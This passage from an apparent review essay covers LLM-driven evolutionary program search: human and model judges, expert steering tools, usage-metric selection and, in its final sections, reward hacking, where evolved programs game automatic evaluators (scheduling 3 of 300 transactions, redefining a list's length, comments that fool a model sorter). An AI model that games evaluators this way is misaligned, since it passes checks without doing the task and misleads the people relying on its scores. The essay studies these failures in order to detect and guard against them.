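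*EvoMaestro* (2026) describes one of the systems closest to using human judgement as the selection signal. Experts can compare the programs in an evolutionary search, guide the search in plain language, combine promising ideas and prune unproductive directions. Pruning is a kind of selection, but the experts don't vote on each candidate. In a study with 12 participants, the system improved their understanding of the search and reduced their mental workload.

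*MoGraphGPT* (2025) is closer in subject matter. Its users make 2D games and animations with a language model that writes separate code for each element, and they adjust the result with text and graphical controls. They direct the making of a scene rather than breed competing versions of it.

Yu and colleagues also mention work by Clark, Hejna and Sadigh in which people rank the movements of a four-legged robot. In that work, the model writes numerical settings for a reward rather than the reward's code.

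By Takagi's figures, one person could judge 200 to 400 pictures before tiring, roughly ten times as many candidates as ICPL used. It is less certain that a language model could generate that many pictures worth comparing, given the repetition that Gurkan and colleagues found.

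## Can a model or a usage metric stand in for the human judge?

A model can do much of the judging, as long as people keep checking the programs it ranks highest. Usually, people judge a sample of the programs, and a model that predicts their preferences scores the rest. People judge again when its predictions are uncertain or when the search reaches programs unlike those in the sample. A panel's 800 judgements could then guide a search over many thousands of programs.

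For example, a model trained on the panel's first votes may have learned only to prefer walking figures that stay upright. Once none of the figures fall, that preference is little help in judging which of two has the better stride.

If the stand-in gives probabilities, it is easy to see when it is unsure, because a prediction near 50% means it can't tell which of two candidates people would prefer. But if people judge only those pairs, they won't catch the mistakes the stand-in makes confidently, and these put bad programs at the top of the ranking. People should therefore also judge some of the highest-scoring candidates, however confident the stand-in is.

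### A judge that uses the program first

Most model judges of software read the code and perhaps look at a screenshot, whereas human judges use the software. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model predicts human preferences better if an AI agent uses the application first.

Chi and colleagues' 6,858 pairs of websites come from Arena, where a user asks for a website, tries versions built by two anonymous models, and votes for one. The sites include games, simulations and data tools. Chi and colleagues removed ties and kept only votes from users who had spent one to ten minutes on the sites. Half of these users spent more than three minutes.

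An agent running on GPT 5.6 Luna took up to 30 actions on each site, such as clicking, typing or dragging, and chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. A judge model then received the code, a screenshot and a recording of the session, and predicted the user's vote. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, agreement with users was as follows:

| What the judge saw | Agreement with users |
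|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and a screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code, a screenshot and a recording of the site in use | 69.1% |

More than half of the gain came from the screenshot. GPT 5.6 Luna showed no significant gain as the judge. A small model trained on 20,160 earlier votes reached 70–71% with recordings. Using the site helped most with simulations and games.

In a search over thousands of programs, the judge may not need to see the full recording of each one. In a separate test on games, a trained judge without access to the code agreed with 64.4% of votes when it saw one frame, 67.8% with four frames and 69.3% with all 26.

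Chi and colleagues also tested whether models could tell working features from broken ones in 222 versions of games. Playing the game raised accuracy from 77.0% to 81.6%, but the 81.6% is an average of two very different rates. GPT 5.6 Sol, the strongest model they tried, recognised 92.1% of the working features but only 71.1% of the broken ones, so a program with a hidden fault has a fair chance of getting past this judge.

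The judge's feedback can also guide repairs. GPT 5.6 Luna had five attempts to fix each broken feature and checked its own work after each attempt. It repaired 75.5% of them when it could play the game and 55.4% when it could only read the code. This repair loop is close to an evolutionary search with a single parent, so the result is encouraging for the method. However, GPT 5.6 Sol judged which repairs had worked, and it misses almost three in ten broken features, so some of the repairs counted as successful may have failed.

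Chi and colleagues trained two versions of a small model to build websites, one with a reward model that saw only recordings and the other with a reward model that saw only code. The recording-trained version wrote 35.7% less code, and 11.5% of its sites failed to build, compared with 18.7% for the code-trained version. Among sites that worked, a model judge gave the recording-trained version a win rate 6.7 percentage points above the original model's.

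Each of the two trained models scored higher than the other on the reward model used to train it, so which one looks better depends on the stand-in. No people compared the results. The reward models were also trained without any broken sites, so Chi and colleagues had to add fixed penalties for sites that failed to build or display. A search over programs would need similar checks before its stand-in scores a program.

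### What 69% agreement is worth

Agreement of 69% may be better than it sounds, because each pair has only one user's vote and users disagree with each other. If 75% of users would choose the more popular site in a typical pair, a judge that always picked that site would match only 75% of the votes. A judge that matched 69% would be picking the more popular site 88% of the time. The 75% figure is an assumption that can't be checked with only one vote per pair.

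However, nobody had selected the sites in these pairs for scoring well with the judge. In an evolutionary search, the candidates that the judge scores highest become parents, so those it overrates accumulate among the top-scoring candidates.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the stand-in's score is a candidate's true quality plus a random error, and both follow a bell curve. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, the stand-in picks the better of two random candidates with probability

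1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A stand-in that picks the better of two candidates 69% of the time has scores that correlate with quality at about 0.56. The square of that correlation, about 32%, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects quality, and the rest is error. So if the search picks the top scorer out of 100 candidates, about two-thirds of that candidate's lead over the average score is error. When both candidates are in the top tenth by score, the stand-in picks the better one only about 58% of the time.

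This treats users' votes as the truth, which slightly underrates the stand-in. It also assumes that errors are random, which overrates the stand-in, because in a real search the next generation inherits whatever raised its parents' scores, including features the stand-in wrongly rewarded.

Small differences in a judge's accuracy matter a lot over many rounds. In the simple search described earlier, where each new program replaces its parent if the judge prefers it, a judge with 69% accuracy makes progress only if more than 31% of new programs are improvements. With a judge that is 58% accurate, more than 42% must be improvements. Raising accuracy from 65.6% to 69.1% lowers that threshold by 3.5 percentage points.

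Extra votes from a model also help less than extra votes from people. If five people are each right 69% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 82% of the time. Running the same model five times will mostly repeat the same mistakes.

### When the highest scores stop tracking quality

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) reports this problem among the candidates its search had selected. It introduced QDAIF, a method in which a language model judges both the quality and the kind of each candidate. The candidates were short texts, such as stories about a spy and a politician. A text's fitness was the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether it was a good story on the topic. The model also classified each story as romance or horror, which determined its cell in a MAP-Elites archive. The search could keep the highest-rated story of each kind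 without anyone writing a formula for quality or genre.

Six people then rated 140 texts from the searches on a five-point scale, with two people rating each text. Their ratings generally rose with the model's score, but the correlation disappeared for scores between 0.995 and 1. The model was most confident about these texts, so a search that consulted people only when the model was unsure would have missed the problem.

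The human ratings also changed the ranking of the methods:

| How the texts were produced | Average human rating (out of 5) | Human score for quality and variety |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, no search | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| Search for quality only | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| QDAIF | 3.90 | 0.772 |

QDAIF was clearly the best by the model's own scores, but human raters scored it about the same as a fixed prompt with no search. The quality-only search spent 2,000 steps looking for texts with high scores, and people liked the results less than texts from the fixed prompt. The prompt contained good hand-written examples throughout, which probably helped. Each method also had only 15 texts, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

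Four runs replaced the model's answers with a cruder measure, a comparison of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Human ratings were lower in each than in the matching QDAIF run, in one case 2.1 compared with 4.3.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests using several different models as judges, in the hope that they have different blind spots. The method also needs someone to name the kinds of variety in advance. When the search sorted stories by whether the hero was the spy or the politician, many of the stories neglected the interaction between the two characters.

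### Scores or comparisons

According to *AI Finds A Way*, the developers of an evolutionary safety-testing system found that their search had begun to fool the model that scored its candidates, and that a comparison-based judge was harder to fool.

One possible reason is that a comparison puts a new candidate next to one that has already done well. If both use the same trick, neither gains an advantage from it, whereas a scoring model may give both full marks. Comparison also did better than separate scores on Zhou and colleagues' contest programs, although that test used ordinary pairs.

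Model judges can also be unreliable when comparing two outputs. In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to choose the better of two online comments written by other models. When one or both comments barely resembled natural language, neither judge chose reliably, even if one comment was clearly better. Swapping the order of the comments didn't fix this. Programs that no longer run are easy to filter out, but a working program can still look very unlike anything in the judge's training data.

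A model trained on comparisons can still judge each item separately. The reward model in Chi and colleagues' study learned from pairs, but it gives each website its own score, which a search can push up like any other score.

### Asking people what counts as different

People's judgements can also be used to learn which candidates count as different, while quality is scored separately. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds the cells of a MAP-Elites archive this way, without hand-chosen features.

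The judge sees three candidates and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. From many such answers, a model learns to place candidates on a map where similar ones lie close together. If the judge says that candidate 2 is more like candidate 1 than candidate 3 is, training reduces

max(0, m + d(1,2) − d(1,3))

where d is the distance between two candidates on the map and m is a fixed margin. The expression reaches zero once candidate 2 is closer to candidate 1 than candidate 3 is by at least m. Regions of the map then serve as the archive's cells. For walking figures, one direction on the map might turn out to run from bouncy to gliding, even if nobody had thought of that feature.

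The first answers are about random candidates, most of them poor, so Ding and colleagues ask again about candidates that the search has found since, and redraw the map. In a task with a simulated robot arm, this raised the combined score for quality and variety from 54.5, when they asked only at the start, to 72.5. Using the true measure of variety gave a score of 74.8.

In a maze, asking again raised the score from 35.6 to 42.0 when Ding and colleagues counted every solution found during the search, but it slightly lowered the final archive's score, from 23.7 to 22.5.

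This is useful evidence for going back to the judges, but a formula supplied the answers in both tasks. In a third task, which evolved images, the answers came from a model trained on human similarity judgements. People judged only the final sets, and 58.4% of their answers favoured the evolved images, compared with 31.9% for the top-scoring images from ordinary sampling. None of the candidates were programs. *Diversity from Human Feedback*, also from 2023, proposed a similar method.

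Later work has also used models to recognise differences. In *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025), a model judged whether two solutions to a problem took different approaches and agreed with human labels on 78 of 100 pairs. Of the 50 pairs that humans had labelled as taking the same approach, the model called 13 different. At that rate, a filter for near-duplicates would still send about a quarter of them to the human judges.

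A program's comments can also mislead such a model. *AI Finds A Way* describes ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles and uses a model to sort them by the skills they need. In one test, the puzzles came with comments listing skills the code didn't use, and the model sorted the puzzles by those listed skills. The resulting archive appeared varied but was full of irrelevant code. The developers fixed this by hiding these descriptions from the sorting model. A search with a stand-in judge could similarly remove comments before judging.

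### Letting users decide

Companies with large audiences can instead use their users' behavior as a stand-in for the human judge. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites parts of the software that recommends videos, including the ranking model's reward function. REvolve also evolves reward functions, but it uses votes where the YouTube system uses live metrics.

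One agent proposes changes and tests them on past data. A second agent ranks the results once a day, tries the most promising changes on real users and stops experiments that look unpromising. Both agents read a shared journal of earlier results before choosing what to do next. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

The tests on past data themselves stand in for the live metrics, and a careless choice of test would favour clicks. Clicks are easier to predict than satisfaction, so a model that predicts only clicks makes smaller errors than one that predicts both. Choosing the reward function with the smallest error would therefore tend to select clicks alone. Wang and colleagues instead use measures such as how well the model's predictions match long watches.

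Their evolved reward function raised one metric by 0.05% across YouTube and another by 0.17% on the part of the site where they tested it. If a metric's standard deviation across users is about equal to its mean, an experiment needs roughly 60 million users in each group to detect a 0.05% change reliably. Statistical adjustments can reduce that number, but few developers will have enough users to select programs this way.

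*AgentX* (2026) reports a similar system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. In three weeks it turned 374 ideas into 10 changes that were ready to launch. Ideas succeeded or failed based on live experiments, and a change could be rejected if "guardrail" metrics showed that it did harm elsewhere. The reported benefits were 0.561% more time spent in the app and over 100 million yuan in annualised revenue.

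Other systems leave more decisions to engineers. In *Weight Coding* (2026), an agent edits the numbers inside a trained recommendation model, and engineers choose which versions to test on users and which to release. *AutoLR* (2026) prepares changes for a launch review that also considers business guardrails and whether the code is ready.

These metrics record what people do, which may differ from what they would endorse. Someone can watch videos for an hour and wish they hadn't. In a live experiment each user normally gets only one version, so nobody compares the two as REvolve's judges did.

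*AgentX* calls live experiments the signal most aligned with real value. That may be true of value to the company, but people could spend more time in an app because its recommendations are better or because they find it harder to stop. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that user satisfaction can't be observed directly. Their agent can use survey responses as well as watch time, but the winning reward function added a signal for active engagement with the site. The paper doesn't name the metrics that decided the launches, so it is hard to tell how much users' stated opinions counted.

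For a program that designs an interface, a usage metric and users' own judgement could differ widely. Hiding the "cancel subscription" button would probably keep more subscribers, but few of them would vote for it. A guardrail on complaints might catch this, if someone thought to add one. Showing some users both versions and asking which they would keep is a more general check.

A search with human judges could also copy the ways recommendation teams catch lucky results. The agent in *Weight Coding* measures large effects again on other days and drops any that change direction. *Try Before You Evolve* (2026) uses one set of user data to select rewrites and keeps a later set out of the search until the final report. A panel with 800 judgements could likewise reserve 100 for comparing pairs of top-ranked programs. That would measure the stand-in's accuracy on those programs to within about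 ten percentage points.

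## Can experts steer the search without scoring every program?

Experts can steer a search without scoring every program if an automatic evaluator ranks all the candidates and the experts step in occasionally to choose a parent, stop a line of programs, suggest an edit or rewrite the evaluator. One person can then influence a search that produces far more programs than anyone could review, although most selection still depends on the evaluator's rankings.

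Suppose a simulator scores walking figures by distance, and an expert checks the results once an hour. The leading figure is very tall and gets its distance by toppling forwards. The expert could ban it from becoming a parent, ask the model to give a shorter figure longer strides, or change the score so that a fall counts as zero. The ban removes only one figure, and the search may soon produce another like it because falling still scores well. Changing the score removes that advantage for every figure that falls.

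| What the expert does | What it affects | Does it change the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a parent | Selection | No |
| Bans a program from becoming a parent | Selection | No |
| Combines two chosen programs | Selection and crossover | No |
| Suggests an edit | Mutation | No |
| Gives credit for partial success | Fitness | Not if the best possible program stays the same |
| Changes what the evaluator measures | Fitness | Often |

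The entries in the last column are not always clear-cut. If the expert bans every figure that doesn't swing its arms, the search will favour arm swings even though the score doesn't measure them. Enough bans of this kind amount to a second, unwritten goal. Rewriting the evaluator, however, may correct the measurement without changing the goal, as when an expert who always wanted walking starts scoring falls as zero.

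### What eight experts asked for

The steering system EvoMaestro covers the first four rows of the table. Its developers began by interviewing three software engineers and five graduate students who regularly solve optimisation problems. Each explored a finished ShinkaEvolve run of about 50 programs for planning a drone's flight path while thinking aloud.

*EvoMaestro* reports that even fifty programs were too many for people to follow. They felt overwhelmed by the scores and code but still couldn't tell what idea each program was trying out. Two of them got the most help from the model's short descriptions of its own edits, which were easy to miss in the interface. The team separately interviewed a co-author with long experience of ShinkaEvolve, who had resorted to pasting programs into ChatGPT to ask how they worked and kept scores and program numbers on paper.

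The participants wanted to intervene as well as watch. One wanted to choose which programs kept evolving and stop the others to save resources, and wanted the search to run by itself but pause at checkpoints. Another doubted that people should combine programs by hand, since this might go against the point of evolutionary computation. This worry is reasonable, because evolution is useful partly for trying combinations that no expert would have picked.

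### Suggest, Merge, Ban and the pace of the search

Suggest lets the expert pick a parent and describe the next change in plain language. A model drafts a suggestion first, which the expert can use, edit or ignore. Merge creates a new program from two existing ones. Ban stops a program from becoming a parent again. The expert can also let the search run freely, have it pause between generations, or step through it one program at a time.

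For Merge, the expert picks the first program and the system recommends five partners for it, ranked by

r = λd + (1 − λ)q

where d is how much the partner differs from the first program and q is the partner's score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. By default λ is 0.6. A partner with the top score but a difference of only 0.2 gets 0.52, while one with a middling score of 0.5 and a difference of 0.9 gets 0.74. (Partners from another island or from the archive also get a small bonus.) The default therefore favours a different program over a good one, which makes sense for crossover, since combining two near-copies achieves little.

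By default, d compares the model's written reasoning about the programs instead of their code. This helps when two very different pieces of code carry out the same idea, but an inaccurate description can make two similar programs look different. Experts can switch to comparing code.

The interface also flags programs that might deserve a look, by default those that score at least 15% better than their parent. The flags don't affect selection.

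### Seven days with one expert

The co-author then used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over seven days. His task, adapted from a programming competition, was to route traffic through a large computing cluster with little congestion and few changes to its optical switches. Each program had 50 seconds to run. GPT-5 wrote the starting program, and the expert wrote no code.

The search first produced 92 programs on its own, and the best scored about 44,000. The expert read in a model-written overview that the top programs had converged on two strategies and that earlier attempts to search until a time limit had mostly failed. He wondered whether the best programs were using all the time allowed. Their test results showed that the slowest took 20 seconds, so at least 30 seconds went unused.

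He used Suggest to tell the model to keep searching until just before the limit, and the resulting program scored 44,500. He noticed that a different program spread traffic in a way that complemented the 44,000-point leader, and merging the two produced a program that scored 45,000. He banned the last program in a line that had lagged behind the others, and banned more dead ends before leaving the search to run by itself again. Over the week he intervened less and less. The search produced over 200 programs, and the best, the 144th, scored 45,800.

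The default flag would have missed both successful interventions, which improved on the leading program by about 1% and 2%. Even the full rise from 44,000 to 45,800 is only 4%. Users can lower the threshold, and probably should do so late in a search.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the expert. *EvoMaestro* reports no run that continued from the same 92 programs without steering, and a search that had reached 44,000 unsteered might have kept improving. Several unsteered continuations with the same number of programs would help show how much the expert added. The paper presents the week only as an illustration of how an expert might work, and acknowledges that the expert, as a co-author, may have been unusually persistent and inclined to like the system.

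Steering also took sixteen hours for about 200 programs, or nearly five minutes each. If the programs had produced 30-second clips, three people could each have watched all of them in less total time. But a vote between clips would not have revealed the unused 30 seconds of running time. An evaluator that reported running times to the model might have, so automatic feedback could probably replace some of the expert's contribution. The merge would be harder to replace, because somebody had to notice that two methods would work well together.

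### How much a hint can help

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes an experiment in which AlphaEvolve worked on a problem about Nikodym sets, both with and without an expert's hint. A set of points in a finite grid of q² points is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible.

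Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points growing roughly as q log q. The mathematicians then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, but not how to do it. It immediately found sets that came close, and eventually matched the figure. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 points and q^(3/2) is about a million. The hint didn't change the evaluator or the way the search chose parents.

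This is much better evidence for hints than the EvoMaestro run, but it comes from a problem with a known answer. The hint may have helped the model recall the published construction, and on an open problem nobody could be sure that such a hint was true. The same paper reports that AlphaEvolve always did much better for users who were experts in the problem, and that it gets as much as it can out of advice while keeping to the main idea. Poor advice could therefore keep the search on a poor idea.

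### Does a better interface make steering easier?

The EvoMaestro team compared its interface with ShinkaEvolve's web interface. Twelve people used both, on searches of about 50 programs each. They had 15 minutes to find promising programs and understand their strategies, then 10 minutes to intervene. ShinkaEvolve's interface has no controls for intervening, so when using it they wrote down what they would have done.

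Participants rated their workload on a scale from 1 to 7, where lower is better:

| Median rating | EvoMaestro | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.08 | 4.25 |
| Mental demand | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Frustration | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Effort | 3.5 | 3.5 |

They also felt they understood the search better, with an average rating of 6.20 out of 7 compared with 4.65. Their highest-rated feature was a chat assistant that explains the programs.

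These are ratings of how well people felt they understood the search, and the study didn't measure the quality of the programs they produced. EvoMaestro both arranged the information differently and let people act on a live search, so either change could have lowered their frustration. Three of the twelve participants had also been in the earlier interviews that shaped the design.

Several participants said they trusted the results more because they could intervene. That added trust would be justified if the interventions improved the programs, but the study didn't measure program quality. It therefore can't rule out that people trusted the results more simply because they had helped produce them.

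### Finding out what to ask for

EvoMaestro's expert worked with a fixed evaluator, but in a study of AlphaEvolve by its developers at Google DeepMind, experts spent much of their time changing the evaluator. The study followed 11 mathematicians at universities in the United States and Europe for three months as they worked on problems they chose in combinatorics, geometry and probability. They ran more than 2,300 experiments, an average of about 210 each.

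Some participants rarely wrote code. They described a problem in words, and an assistant wrote the starting program, the evaluator and the code for drawing the results. They tried the setup in a quick local test, corrected it and launched the search. One participant didn't think long about the first description because it was easier to see what the assistant guessed and fix that.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* defines "intentmaking" as working out what one wants by trying versions of it on the system, and "sensemaking" as working out what the results mean. The mathematicians alternated between the two. One participant's record shows a series of short experiments on the same problem, each adjusted after the last, before any multi-day runs. So the mathematicians mostly selected among experiments and left AlphaEvolve to select among programs.

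A discussion between a participant and a member of the AlphaEvolve team shows what such an adjustment involves. The problem was to cut all the edges of a figure using as few hyperplanes as possible, where a hyperplane divides a space in two as a straight line divides a page. AlphaEvolve easily found solutions up to a point and then got stuck. The score counted only hyperplanes, so it did not measure whether a new attempt was getting closer to using one fewer.

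The participant asked about partial scores, such as 5.1 for a solution that uses six hyperplanes but nearly manages with five. One option was to give credit for cutting most of the edges, but the participant warned that cutting 99% of them can be a very different problem from cutting all of them. The team member proposed a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but still prefer complete ones.

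A short calculation shows how high the penalty has to be. Let the cost of a solution be

h + c·m

where h is the number of hyperplanes, m is the number of missed edges and c is the penalty for each one. One more hyperplane can always cut one more edge, so adding m hyperplanes completes any solution, at a total cost of h + m. If c is greater than 1, this is cheaper than leaving the edges uncut, so the lowest possible cost always belongs to a complete solution and the goal stays the same.

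With c = 2, five hyperplanes that miss ten edges score 25, and five that miss one edge score 7, where lower is better. The score therefore reflects progress, but a complete solution with six hyperplanes still ranks ahead of both, with a score of 6. With c = 0.1, five hyperplanes that miss four edges would score 5.4 and beat the complete solution, so the search would be solving a different problem. Even a high penalty doesn't fully resolve the participant's objection, because a solution that misses one edge may be impossible to repair, and the search could spend a long time on such near misses.

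Partial credit has worked elsewhere. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a search for cylinders that all touch each other. Scoring the distances between the cylinders led to faster and more successful searches than simply counting how many touched.

### Changing the evaluator partway through

The mathematicians often watched an exploratory experiment for a while and then restarted it with a modified setup. Restarting avoids mixing scores from two evaluators. If the expert with the walking figures changed the score during a run and kept the old numbers, a toppling figure with an old score of 8 metres would still rank above one that actually walks and scores 5. A search that continues with a new evaluator has to rescore its old programs.

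When the goal changes, an automatic evaluator can rescore old programs using only computing time, but a panel of human judges has to vote again on any that are kept in the search. This gives steering an advantage over voting, particularly early on, when an expert is likely to change the goal several times.

Frequent revision also causes mistakes. Participants struggled to tell their many experiments apart, and one wanted a tree of the modifications and an easier way to restore old versions. Another said the assistant sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code when asked to update one function. A search that starts with a damaged evaluator may optimize for an unintended goal, so it seems worth comparing each new evaluator with the previous version before a long run.

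### Cheating that the checks missed

Exploits were a frequent problem in the study. One mathematician described a program that created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. An evaluator that relied on that length would accept whatever number the program returned. Another participant said that experiments that seemed to be doing well were often cheating.

AlphaEvolve's developers had already collected many common exploits and given them to a model that checked each setup before the search began. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the checker was good at finding the known patterns, but exploits still commonly appeared during searches. The paper gives no counts, so we can't tell how many exploits the checker prevented. The checker's task is hard because it has to predict exploits from the evaluator alone, while the search can try thousands of programs against that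 evaluator until one exploits it.

The mathematicians often got their quickest clues to problems from the chart of scores. Beyond the chart, they mostly looked at the mathematical objects the programs had built and at pictures of those objects. They seldom found problems by reading code, because a single program could be over 1,000 lines long. They also used model-written summaries, which were vague but helped them decide whether to examine a program more closely.

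Pictures suit experts who know the mathematics better than the programming. Someone who knows how spheres should pack may notice an impossible arrangement immediately. But a picture shows only what its code draws, and the assistant wrote that code too. A picture also can't show whether an arrangement is part of a general pattern or a lucky find, a question that participants raised. Some let a search continue after a good result to see whether simpler solutions would appear.

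The study had no comparison group, and the participants faced no strict limits on computing. Mathematicians who had to pay for each experiment would probably try fewer vague ideas. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check by computer. Even so, in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026), a paper from the study, the mathematician still has to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics, interpret what the search finds and supply the proofs.

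### One expert, thousands of programs

An AlphaEvolve experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs. If 1% of 20,000 programs contained a promising idea, an expert who looked closely at a random sample of 20 would have only an 18% chance of seeing at least one of them. In practice, experts mostly look at the programs with the highest scores. This helps them catch exploits, because successful exploits score high, but it is a poor way to find a good idea in a program that doesn't work well yet.

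Summaries are meant to cover the rest, but *EvoMaestro* acknowledges that they can be wrong in ways an expert won't notice. In the seven-day run, a summary prompted the question about unused time, and the expert checked the measured running times before he intervened. He was less careful when he banned the lagging program. He had discussed its line with the chat assistant and concluded that the line added a lot of complexity for little gain. That may well have been correct, but nobody continued the line to check.

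EvoMaestro tested its interface with up to about 200 programs and doesn't claim that it would work with thousands. AlphaEvolve's interface handles searches with that many, but it is harder to establish which ideas its users missed, because they can't report in interviews what they didn't notice.

### When a weak program has good descendants

A program's score can be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, studied coding agents that improve themselves by editing their own code. Measures based on an agent's own test results correlated with the later success of its lineage at 0.27 to 0.44. A measure that also counted the results of the agent's existing descendants reached 0.63 to 0.78.

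The better measure adds up the tests passed by an agent and all its descendants, then divides by the number of tests they took. Suppose each agent takes 10 tests. Agent P passes 5, and its three children pass 8, 7 and 8. Agent Q passes 6, and its three children pass 5, 6 and 5. Q did better than P on its own tests, but P and its children passed 28 of 40 (70%), while Q and its children passed 22 of 40 (55%). The search should therefore spend more time on P's descendants.

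This evidence may exaggerate the problem for ordinary program search. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied edit themselves, so an agent can do badly on the tests but be good at making improvements, and can pass that skill on. In a search for walking programs, the same outside model edits every program, so only the code and ideas carry over.

But early scores can mislead in ordinary searches too. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a search that began with four different approaches to a programming problem. One first scored 17.83, higher than two of the others. Its three descendants scored 17.47, 17.47 and 28.74, while the other three lines all eventually passed 92. An expert who had banned the two weakest starting programs would have ended two of the three lines that succeeded.

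That search used an automatic rule instead of an expert. The rule gave each line a share of the effort based on its quality and how its descendants were doing. The disappointing line ended up with 3 descendants, while the others had 8, 16 and 18. One example from one run doesn't show that the rule beats an expert's judgement, but a rule like this can at least keep track of every line, which a person can't do in a large search.

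An expert may know something that the scores don't reflect, such as that an approach can never work for larger problems, and a ban is then justified. When the expert merely finds an approach unpromising, it would be safer to make its programs less likely to be selected as parents. A program with a 2% chance of selection in each draw has an 87% chance of being selected at least once in 100 draws. Few draws would go to it, but the expert could still find out if the judgement was wrong.

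## How do evolved programs exploit an automatic evaluator?

Evolved programs usually exploit an automatic evaluator by skipping a part of the task the evaluator doesn't check. An *exploit* is a candidate that scores well this way, and the behaviour is usually called *reward hacking*.

Exploits matter even when people make the final choice, because most practical searches filter candidates automatically before anyone sees them. Suppose a simulator ranks 100 walking figures by distance and passes the top ten to a panel. If ten very tall figures get furthest by toppling forwards, the panel sees only falls. It can't choose the figures that walk well, because the filter has already removed them.

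The evidence on how evolved programs exploit an evaluator comes from automatically scored searches and from tests of AI agents. Nobody seems to have measured such exploitation in a search with human votes.

### How an exploit spreads

Selection can spread a fault from one program to most of the population. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 exploits the evaluator, its offspring inherit the exploit, and candidates with the exploit leave twice as many surviving offspring as the others. The ratio of exploiting candidates to others starts at 1 to 99 and doubles each round. Exploiting candidates therefore make up 39% of the population after six rounds, 56% after seven and 91% after ten.

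How quickly an exploit spreads depends on how the search uses scores to choose parents. Under FunSearch's Boltzmann rule, a toppling figure that gets 4 metres further than all the others is e^(4/T) times as likely to become a parent as any one of them, where T is the temperature. That is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 4 and 55 times as likely at a temperature of 1. If survival follows the same odds, toppling figures become the majority after five rounds at the higher temperature and after two at the lower.

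Islands delay the spread of an exploit but don't prevent it. If one of ten islands in FunSearch has an exploit with the top score, that island survives every reset, and on average one of the five restarted islands receives a copy. The number of affected islands therefore doubles, on average, with every reset until half of them are affected.

### Three transactions out of 300

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 runs of 200 programs each, covering five tasks and three evolutionary systems: OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. In one task, a program has to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The best program scored about five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. The evaluator measured speed but did not check that the other 297 were scheduled.

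In the worst run on this task, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. If a filter had passed the top tenth of the run to a panel, the panel would have seen 20 versions of that exploit. A check for near-identical code might not have helped much, since the programs differed in their text.

ShinkaEvolve's rank-based rule for picking parents would have limited the damage only at first. With α = 1 and 200 candidates, the rule picks a single top-ranked exploit as the parent 17% of the time, however large its lead in score. Once the exploit's descendants fill the top 69 places, 82% of parents come from them.

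Three of the five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The last column of the table compares evolution with asking the model for independent programs, after Oved and colleagues removed the exploits.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Evolution's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | 2% to 4% |
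| Sending data between clouds | No data sent, or a false price | 2 of 113 for each | −1% to 5% |
| Running a language-model server | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 | Under 1% |
| Packing circles into a square | Nothing improper | 0 of 120 | 1% to 4% |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | Nothing improper | 0 of 120 | 23% to 28% |

The evaluators for the last two tasks check the program's output. In the Heilbronn problem, for example, the aim is to spread points so that no three form a very small triangle, and the evaluator rejects any answer with a point outside the permitted area.

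Even three exploits in 120 runs can distort the reported results, because researchers often run a search many times and report the best result. If 2.5% of runs end in an exploit with an enormous score, the best of 40 runs is an exploit 64% of the time. AdaEvolve appeared to beat independent sampling on the transaction task by a factor of 5.06 before the audit, but only 1.02 after it.

### How much was left after the audit

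The study mainly aimed to compare evolution with independent sampling when both use the same number of tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies measure and charge for model use. Researchers usually let both methods generate the same number of programs. But evolution's prompts are long because they include earlier programs, so each new program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens. A program written from the task description alone took 4,000 to 6,000, so independent sampling gets about six times as many attempts for the same number of tokens.

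On that basis, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where improving an already good program keeps producing better results.

These results depend on the model as well as the task. The main runs used GPT-5 mini. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three computing tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average advantage was 30%, and on the cloud task it was over 50%. The comparison ended when the independent samples ran out, while evolution was still improving. The study therefore shows that evolution's advantage is sometimes very small, but it doesn't give a general figure for current models.

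Tokens may be the wrong unit for comparing search methods when humans are the judges, because a panel spends time on each program it watches, whether that program took 5,000 tokens to generate or 30,000. Comparing equal numbers of programs is fairer, but evolution's advantage with GPT-5 mini is still at most 6% outside the Heilbronn problem. On many tasks, a panel might do nearly as well by choosing among independently generated programs, which would be worth trying before building an evolutionary loop.

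### Programs that kept everything

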